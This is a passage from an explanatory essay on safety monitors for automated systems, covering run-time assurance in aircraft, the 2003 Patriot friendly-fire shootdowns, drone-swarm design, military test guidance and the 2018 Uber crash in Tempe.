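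The Federal Aviation Administration took an interest, and a working group at ASTM, an international standards body, wrote the approach into a standard called F3269. ASTM published it in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard covers drones but also allows for use on crewed aircraft. It defines five components, which fit Auto-GCAS as follows:

| Component | Task | Assurance required | Counterpart in Auto-GCAS |
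|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the system in normal use | None | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted components use them | Full | Checks on position and terrain data |
| Safety monitor | Decides which function should have control | Full | Comparison of escape path and terrain |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one function | Full | Transfer from pilot to autopilot |
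| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Full | Automatic pull-up |

"Full" here means the level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, the function requires level A, the strictest level in aviation, so all four trusted components must meet level A. The saving is possible because these components can be much simpler than the function they protect. The recovery function may also perform less well, as long as it is safe everywhere the complex function operates.

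Once the trusted components are approved, engineers can in principle update the complex function without repeating most of the certification. ASTM adds that engineers should not use run-time assurance to excuse a badly designed complex function. This is sensible because a function that keeps reaching its limits will put the aircraft in recovery much of the time.

### The switching rule

ASTM distinguishes two limits. The outer limit, the "predefined bounds", marks the edge of the safe states, and run-time assurance has failed if the system crosses it. The inner limit is the trigger, which has to leave enough room for the recovery function to work between the two.

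How much room is enough can be stated exactly. Let S be the set of safe states. Let R be the set of states from which the recovery function can keep the system inside S from then on. Let T be the time until the monitor's next check plus the time it takes to switch. The complex function may keep control in state x only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, T) contains every state the system could reach from x within time T, whatever the complex function does. If any of those states lies outside R, the monitor has to switch now.

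If the condition holds at one check and fails at the next, the monitor switches to the recovery function. The system is still inside R when the recovery function takes over, because the earlier check allowed for that delay. The system therefore never leaves S, provided that the condition held at the start. This extends Clark and colleagues' condition, which covered the switching time, to include the interval between checks. ASTM requires designers to account for all the time between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery, although it doesn't print the formula.

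In this example, which uses invented figures, a cart is heading for a wall at 10 m/s under a learned controller that can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². The recovery function is a brake that slows the cart at 4 m/s². The cart needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v, or 12.5 metres from 10 m/s.

Suppose checking and switching take half a second in total. In the worst case, the controller accelerates throughout that time, so the cart covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres a second. It then needs 15.1 metres to stop, so the trigger has to be 20.4 metres from the wall. If the trigger were at 12.5 metres, the cart could pass a check at 12.6 metres and hit the wall at nearly 8 metres a second.

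But a trigger at 20.4 metres can interrupt a controller that is working properly. Such a controller might brake gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and stop one metre from the wall. It would start braking 17.7 metres away, after the monitor had already taken over. Shortening the delay to a tenth of a second moves the trigger to 14.0 metres, which lets the controller finish its stop without interruption.

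Suppose the controller brakes properly on 998 of 1,000 approaches and accelerates towards the wall on the other two:

| Monitor | Trigger at 10 m/s | Collisions | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 0 |
| Ignores a delay of 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 2 | 0 |
| Allows for a delay of 0.5 s | 20.4 m | 0 | 998 |
| Allows for a delay of 0.1 s | 14.0 m | 0 | 0 |

The last two monitors have the same safety record, but one of them intervenes needlessly and prevents the controller from completing its task. A trial of a learned controller therefore has to report needless interventions as well as violations.

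Nagarajan and colleagues describe two designs that combine a learned controller with safeguards. One is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight, with run-time assurance as its first safeguard and the human pilot as its second. The other is an experimental aircraft whose controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from the engineers' model. It has flown over a period of two decades with a human safety pilot ready to take over. These examples show that engineers can build such systems, but Nagarajan and colleagues do not report how often the safeguards fail or interfere.

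These designs also reverse the pilot's role in Auto-GCAS, where the pilot is the unproven function and software performs the recovery. They rely on the pilot to recover from unproven software. ASTM permits both arrangements, which is hard to reconcile with its own definitions. It requires a recovery function to be assured, yet its ground collision example classes even a licensed pilot as unassured, because a licence doesn't cover every way people can fail. A pilot may be a useful last resort, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover a recovery that depends on one.

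### Wrong data and unsafe recoveries

The switching rule depends on accurate measurements. In the dive above, the 50-metre buffer allows for small errors in position and terrain height. If the map could be wrong by more, engineers would have to accept either a higher risk of a crash or, with a larger buffer, more false alarms. Raising the buffer to 200 metres, for example, would move the trigger up to 434 metres, and the system would interrupt every pilot who meant to pull out at 400.

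ASTM addresses this with an input manager, which rejects impossible values and compares independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft behaves. For example, a reported climb should agree with a rise in measured altitude. This will catch many faults, but two sources can reveal an error without showing which value is correct. The pilot at Osan made much the same kind of check when he compared the main and backup horizon displays. He could see that something was wrong, but not where the horizon was. A third source would help if it had its own power supply. Hook and Skoog's design includes a second switch so that the safety monitors can still work when data quality falls.

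The recovery can also be unsafe. Like the car on snow, the cart can start braking on time and still crash. If the floor is wet and the brake slows the cart by only 2 metres a second every second, a monitor that switches to braking 14 metres from the wall can't stop it from hitting the wall at about 7 metres a second. The engineers had calculated R for a dry floor, so it was the wrong set for a wet one. Calculating it for a wet floor would move the trigger to 27 metres from the wall and cause a needless intervention on every dry approach.

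Some aircraft can respond only by ending the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center in which the drone terminates its flight if it crosses a boundary. This is acceptable because the drone flies over unpopulated land. Over a town, terminating the flight could cause the harm the boundary is meant to prevent.

ASTM addresses these limits with what it calls coverage. Designers work out where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and where at least one recovery function can keep the system safe. They may use the system only where the two areas overlap. Overlap isn't quite enough, because a monitor that detects low battery charge can't usefully trigger a recovery function that avoids hills. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition better by asking for a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* recovery.

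### When monitors disagree

Suppose a drone is flying beside a hill at the edge of the area its flight permission allows. The terrain monitor calls for a turn away from the hill, which would take the drone over the boundary, while the boundary monitor calls for a turn toward the hill.

ASTM requires an "arbitrator" to choose between conflicting requests, so that exactly one function has control at any moment, but it leaves the method to the designer. In NASA's version, each monitor sends a manoeuvre and the consequence of ignoring the request to a component called the Moral Compass, which selects the request with the most serious consequence. Its rules can put safety ahead of the mission and human life ahead of the aircraft. The drone would probably turn away from the hill and cross the boundary.

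Ranking the monitors prevents deadlock but doesn't preserve both guarantees. Each monitor's proof assumes that its recovery manoeuvre will run whenever the monitor triggers it. Once the arbitrator overrides the boundary monitor, the proof that the drone stays inside the boundary no longer applies. A state can be in both monitors' recoverable sets even though no single manoeuvre satisfies both monitors.

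The cart example shows this too. Suppose a loaded truck follows three metres behind the cart at the same speed and can slow by only 3 metres per second each second. At full braking, the cart stops in 12.5 metres and the truck in 16.7. The extra 4.2 metres is more than the gap between them, so the truck hits the cart even if both start braking at the same moment. To account for the truck, a monitor would need to brake the cart more gently, but 14 metres from the wall it is too late for that.

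It is better to find a recovery that satisfies both limits and set the trigger for that recovery. If the cart brakes no harder than the truck can, and the delay is still a tenth of a second, the trigger moves to 18.4 metres. Both collisions are then avoidable, provided that the truck starts braking at the same time as the cart. The drawback is that the monitor again takes over just before the controller would have braked, at 17.7 metres. Engineers may be able to work out such joint recoveries in advance for a few monitors, but the number of combinations grows quickly as monitors are added. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration among the problems that still need research.

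### Boundaries that nobody can measure

Terrain is easier to guard against than most hazards because, unlike other aircraft, it stays in place and can be mapped in advance. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions and has developed a system that guards against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. The system performed well in flight tests in 2017, but it needs aircraft to exchange their positions and speeds continuously, and when AFRL described the project, no suitable encrypted data link was available for operational use. The monitor and the recovery were ready, but without the link the system could not reliably locate the boundary.

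Better communications could solve that problem. A rule such as "never fire at a friendly aircraft" is much harder to enforce with a simple monitor. The monitor can check distance from the ground without sharing the pilot's judgement, but whether a radar track is friendly is exactly what the complex function has to determine. A simple monitor can check an identification signal or a flight corridor, but either can be missing or wrong.

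## Patriot air defence: procedures for a weapon that can fire by itself

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews had to judge within seconds whether a radar track was friendly or hostile. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

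### Two firing modes

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic missile system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and tracks are more ambiguous.

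When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to take part in each step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning about the human side of automated air defence, but the Army kept using automatic mode and reduced the crews' training and experience.

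### A Tornado that did not reply

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Tornado aircraft ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded challenge to the track and received no reply. The crew fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

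The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors. One was that the software classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the challenge, using very broad criteria. These were based on anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

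The challenge and reply are part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

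The battery could send Mode 4 challenges but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board believed this made the accident more likely, but it may have made no difference, because the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either if the power failure had disabled the whole IFF system.

The battery was also isolated, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the software was in charge. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

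The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes. The board's conclusion is stronger, because rules need changing if a crew can follow all of them and still shoot down an ally whose IFF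 has failed.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. A battery could then track a target but not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The F/A-18 was lost under this procedure.

On 2 April, the aircraft was near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to its carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and decided that it was itself the target. Because they agreed, both batteries and the command centre became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

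The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted the launchers prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
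| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, neither mode could lead to a launch, so a director who had the wrong mode in mind would have noticed nothing unusual. The mistake became fatal when the order came to take the launchers off standby.

There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile that the radar had reported and found the F/A-18. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks", when they were close together and following the same aircraft. Central Command's published summary gives no reason for the misidentification.

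NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as finding that staff violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. He calls that judgement hindsight. The pilot's father told reporters that the interceptors destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. Even a director who realised the mistake at once would have had very little time to correct it.

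### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

The board was much less happy with the way Patriot identified targets. Its operating protocol was "largely automatic", and crews learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At such a ratio, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. The table assumes that it detects all nine missiles and varies how often it takes a friendly flight for a missile:

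| Friendly flights mistaken for a missile | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 5,000 | About 8 | 9 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

The top row corresponds to the two aircraft that Patriot shot down. A classifier in the bottom row is right about 99.9% of friendly flights, yet a crew that trusts it when it labels a target hostile will be wrong four times out of five.

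As with a car's sensors, checking with a second battery helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose that the second battery confirms every real missile and wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. In the bottom row, this leaves about four false alarms against nine real missiles. But if the same interference fools both batteries, all 41 false alarms remain and the crews feel surer about each of them. The two batteries near Karbala probably shared an error in this way, since interference between radars affects several of them.

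Part of Patriot's problem was therefore that the rules did not distinguish between a mass missile attack, when crews could reasonably trust the software, and crowded friendly airspace, where they needed to doubt it. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, connecting air defence systems so that they share information, and providing safe return corridors for aircraft. It also called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to make that control possible.

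### Sorting the faults

These incidents combined bad design, bad procedures and missing information about the state of the equipment. The classification below is an inference from the inquiries and from Hawley's and Ding's accounts, as are some of the remedies:

| What went wrong | Kind of fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria classified a descending Tornado as a missile | Design | Base the criteria on the enemy's known weapons |
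| Neighbouring radars produced a false missile track | Design | Have the software test tracks for interference |
| The Tornado's return route took no account of Patriot positions | Procedure | Plan safe corridors with the batteries |
| Training focused on generic threats, not false alarms | Procedure | Practise doubtful cases |
| The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed | Missing information | Warn the cockpit of every type of IFF failure |
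| The isolated battery lacked a full air picture and Mode 1 codes | Missing information | Check both before permitting automatic fire |
| The tactical director did not have the firing mode in mind | Missing information | Display the mode and its effect before launchers change status |

The failed IFF is the clearest example of why a procedure may need a monitor. The RAF already had a procedure for aircraft without a working IFF, but, as the Ministry of Defence points out, the crew could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed. They therefore needed a way to detect the failure.

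The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that each aircraft exchange IFF signals with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado be modified so that every type of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The procedural check after take-off would probably have saved ZG710 if its IFF had already failed by then, but it can't detect a failure an hour later. The continuous warning is the better safeguard because it can detect a fault at any point in a flight.

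Ding cites evidence that operational testing had revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. The Army thus had neither changed the design nor written a procedure to deal with a known fault. Ding blames the "waterfall" model of development, in which operators try a system only near the end, when changes are expensive.

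An earlier Patriot failure involved the same choice in a simpler form. In 1991, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error had made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Ding reports that specialists had already written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for long without rebooting it. Nobody was checking whether this assumption was true. The patch would have removed the error through a design change. Until it arrived, an order to reboot at fixed intervals could have limited the error, and a clock showing the time since the last reboot would have revealed whether crews were following the order. Each of these measures would have taken little effort.

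### Writing doctrine and software together

Unlike the procedure for a rifle, the procedure for an autonomous weapon has to cover what the machine does as well as what the soldier does, because each step can also trigger an action by the software. For each order, it should specify who gives it, what mode the machine must be in, what the machine will do next, how the crew can confirm that it has done so, and what they should do if it hasn't. The order to bring launchers to ready leaves out the required mode and what the machine will do next.

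*Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018) proposes a way to write tactics and software for drone swarms as one structure. Giles, then a US Navy commander at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that engineers usually design swarms from the bottom up, starting with how each drone behaves. Her method starts with the mission and divides it into phases, tactics, plays and algorithms, so military doctrine shapes the design from the beginning instead of being added in a manual after the software is finished.

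Giles applies the method to a battle between two swarms, disaster relief, and a maritime mission against smugglers in the Sunda Strait in Indonesia. All three draw on a common stock of tactics, such as "efficient search", "track", "communication relay" and "harass". In the table, the levels, phases and names of tactics are hers. The choice of tactics for this phase, the play and the algorithm are illustrative:

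| Level | Smuggling patrol |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find and follow suspected smugglers |
| Phases | Preflight, ingress, on station, egress, postflight |
| Tactics while on station | Efficient search, then track, with a communication relay |
| Play within efficient search | Divide the area into parallel strips, one for each drone |
| Algorithm within the play | Calculate each drone's strip and the passes needed to cover it |

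A made-up example shows why the levels belong together. Six drones search an area 12 kilometres wide and 20 kilometres long. Each drone searches a strip 2 kilometres wide, and its camera covers a width of 500 metres, so it makes four passes. At 20 metres a second, each pass takes about 17 minutes and the whole search takes 67. The drones can stay on station for 75 minutes, so they finish with eight minutes to spare.

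Now one drone fails. The algorithm divides the area among the other five, which gives each a strip 2.4 kilometres wide. They need five passes, and the search takes 83 minutes. The algorithm has worked as its programmer intended, but the drones will reach their 75-minute limit while still over the sea. Someone who wrote only the tactic would miss this, because "efficient search" means the same for five drones as for six, and someone who wrote only the algorithm might not know the limit. Someone who can see both the tactic and the algorithm can add a rule that the swarm drops part of the area if it loses a drone. That rule requires a monitor that counts the drones still flying.

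Giles also modelled her missions in Monterey Phoenix, the tool that exposed the gap in the underwater search. Her model of the swarm battle produced a trace with potentially undesired behaviour, so she revised the model. She assessed her method on how well it includes doctrine, how easily engineers can reuse its parts, and how accessible it is to users. The method could have all three of these useful qualities and still produce a swarm with no rule for a lost drone. Its structure makes such a gap easier to find if somebody looks for it.

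The same approach would have helped with Patriot. The order to bring launchers to ready resembles one of Giles's plays, and the firing mode determines which algorithm it sets off. Writing out the result for each mode would have made it obvious that "ready" means "fire" in automatic mode with a missile track on the screen. Changing the mode first would not be a full solution, because semi-automatic operation is too slow against ballistic missiles. It would be simpler to call the order "fire" when that is its effect, so that the director at least knows what decision he is making.

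### Current guidance on testing and limits

The Department of Defense's main advice on testing such systems is its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It covers military systems that act physically and independently, whether they use machine learning or complex programmed rules. It explains the relevant policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, but it recommends methods rather than requiring them.

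According to the guidebook, when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. In 2003, much of the risk fell on Patriot's operators instead. They had a minute or less to make up for weaknesses that engineers had left in how the system identified aircraft.

The guidebook offers many methods but little direct help in choosing between a procedure and a monitor. It lists 13 challenges, such as safety, unpredictable "black box" components and cooperation between people and machines. A matrix matches these to methods, including assurance cases, run-time assurance and STPA, the hazard analysis used for the emergency brake. But the choice between a rule and a monitor depends on the particular behaviour. "Safety", for example, covers both a missing IFF code and a false missile track, which need different safeguards. A programme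 would first have to do the hazard analysis, then ask whether a crew could prevent each problem it identified and whether anything observable would reveal it.

The guidebook lists run-time assurance among the methods for carrying out tests. This makes sense because a trusted monitor can protect people and equipment while testers try unproven software. If the tests depended on the monitor, switching it off afterwards would be a mistake, because the evidence would apply only to the software and monitor together.

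The guidebook also recommends task-based certification. For Patriot, this could have meant approving automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but not at anti-radiation missiles until tests showed that the software could tell them from aircraft. This would have protected the Tornado from an automatic launch. But approval by task depends on how well the system can tell which task it is performing. It would not have protected the F/A-18, because the software had classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

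In more recent work at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that acquisition programmes specify what a system must do but still rarely treat what it must *not* do as a formal requirement. Engineers would derive these "negative requirements" from hazards and policy, trace each one to a part of the design, and test it in scenarios. A separate software component, the "sidecar", would enforce the prohibitions however often engineers updated the mission software, much as a trusted monitor does in run-time assurance. Engineers would check the system against the same prohibitions after every update.

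This is a sensible arrangement for software that changes often, but Fasano and Silva developed it from literature and case material without testing any algorithm. On Patriot, a sidecar, like any other simple monitor, could not enforce the most important prohibition for an air defence weapon, "Never fire at a friendly aircraft." It could enforce a rule about the battery's own state, such as "Do not fire automatically if the Mode 1 codes are missing," because software can reliably check whether the codes are there.

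Such a rule would still be hard to apply "under any conditions", as Fasano and Silva's definition of negative requirements demands. If missing codes or a lost link always prevented automatic fire, an enemy could easily disable a battery by cutting its communications just before launching ballistic missiles at it. It might be better to block automatic fire only at tracks that could plausibly be aircraft. The prohibition would then have an exception, and somebody would have to show that the exception is safe.

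### Whether a supervising operator can prevent a mistake

A person who watches an automated weapon and can stop it both monitors the weapon and begins any response. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has described the system as having human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Since 2003, people have disputed whether the override protects anyone.

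The Defense Science Board assumed that it does when it called for more operator control. The Tornado inquiry offers some support, because the software would probably have corrected itself after a delay, and a wider air picture would have helped the crew recognise the aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based combat system. It names training, processes and policies as the factors that shape how far operators defer to automation. If so, an organisation can correct a crew's excessive trust in the software.

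Hawley doubts that crews can reliably monitor the system and step in when needed. The general who asked him to investigate the shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very poor at staying alert through the boredom and slow to grasp the situation when they have to step in. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with somebody at the console. After 2003, the Army changed its training to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

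Ding thinks that even more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information. The two shortages are connected, because getting information takes time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crew needs 10 seconds to take in a track, 5 to repeat the IFF challenge and 10 to decide. Asking headquarters through a neighbouring battery takes another 45, which brings the total to 70 seconds, more than the minute available. With a direct link and an answer in 15 seconds, the total is 40. The operator is equally skilled in both cases, but can make a useful decision only in the second. Without the answer from headquarters, the operator sees only the information the software has already used, and has no good reason to overrule it.

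More time does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on radar. The crew made the decision to fire, using the ship's Aegis combat system. Several crew members reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Ding cites a reconstruction in which the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land, without alerting the crew. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received data about the Navy aircraft. An alert that the number had changed would have been more useful than another minute.

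A more recent case further weakens the argument from lack of time. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American Super Hornet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that word of a possible friendly fire incident spread. The investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The supervisors had a direct warning from outside the weapon's own sensors, but it did not prompt an order. The warning would have had a better chance of stopping the firing if procedures had required an immediate cease-fire after any such call, without waiting for a senior officer to be convinced. The call would need authentication, because an enemy on the same circuit could otherwise use it to stop the ship defending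 itself.

Requiring human approval for every launch also carries risks. After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles, which may arrive before anyone can obtain permission. He thinks it effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that it was luck that Iraq fired no more missiles. He accepts near-autonomous operation during a mass missile attack, when operators approving each shot could be overwhelmed.

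The evidence supports Hawley's view of the last minute before a launch and the Defense Science Board's view of much of what comes earlier. An operator can't correct a wrong classification in seconds by looking at the same screen. Before an attack, though, the operator can check whether the codes are loaded, whether the link to headquarters works and whether allied aircraft are due back through the area, and can keep the battery out of automatic mode if there is a problem. Noticing a missing code hours ahead is easier than recognising an allied Tornado in the seconds before a launch. Conditions can change after the check, so software should keep monitoring them and alert the crew when one fails.

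## Driverless cars in Tempe and Austin: when people or fleet data do the monitoring

Like a Patriot crew, the operator of an Uber test car in 2018 had to watch a machine that was usually right and step in within seconds when it was wrong. On the night of 18 March, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had spent five of the last six seconds looking down. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own records. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States. It can recommend changes but not enforce them.)

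### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and software, which drove the car round a mapped route while an operator sat at the wheel. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
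| 6.0 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detected her about 107 metres away |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Lidar detected her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle travelling in the next lane | The car came out of a curve, 74 metres away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
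| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling in the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 1.0 | Bicycle in the car's path | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | An alarm sounded as the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel |
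| 0 | | The car hit her at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. As a result, it treated her as a new object after each change and did not predict that she would keep walking across the road.

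Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. But Uber had not included this kind of crossing among the goals that its software could assign to a pedestrian.

When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within two limits. Braking could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, and it could not increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second.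 If the collision was unavoidable within those limits, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact.

Without the delay, the car would have started braking with 1.2 seconds left, about 22 metres from the woman. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with both limits still in place, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph because the braking would have built up so slowly. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. By the same calculation, the higher limit would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

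The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency brake, but Uber's system switched them off whenever its software was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake module could not set priorities between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency brake would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

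Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research in Britain re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems before Uber resumed testing that December, so Uber probably could have kept the factory brake from the start.

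### Nobody was watching the operator

Uber's last safeguard was a procedure for the operator. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, take control in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. She was not allowed to use a phone.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared this work. One sat ready to take over, and the other took notes on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which simplified note-taking. The company also removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

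A camera inside the car recorded the operator. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, about 23 minutes earlier. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

Nobody saw any of this until afterwards. Managers at Uber sometimes checked recordings, but infrequently and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell how many checks it took to find the 18. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and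 she had received a performance award in late 2017.

After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that monitors the one at the wheel. If that person looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.

The delay before the chime sounds can determine whether the operator has time to stop the car. At 44 mph the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so full braking had to start about 1.1 seconds before impact. If an operator needs one second to look up and another to recognise the danger and brake, the chime must sound at least 3.1 seconds before impact. The Tempe operator looked down 6 seconds before impact, so a chime after two seconds would have given her enough time, but one after four seconds would have been too late. Uber also cut its maximum test speed to 25 mph, which shortens the stopping distance to about seven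 metres.

A short delay would cause more false alarms, for example when an operator checks the tablet. But an attention monitor can be useful without catching the final glance. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor who received reports of the first few could have told her to stop the car.

### How well people watch a machine that rarely fails

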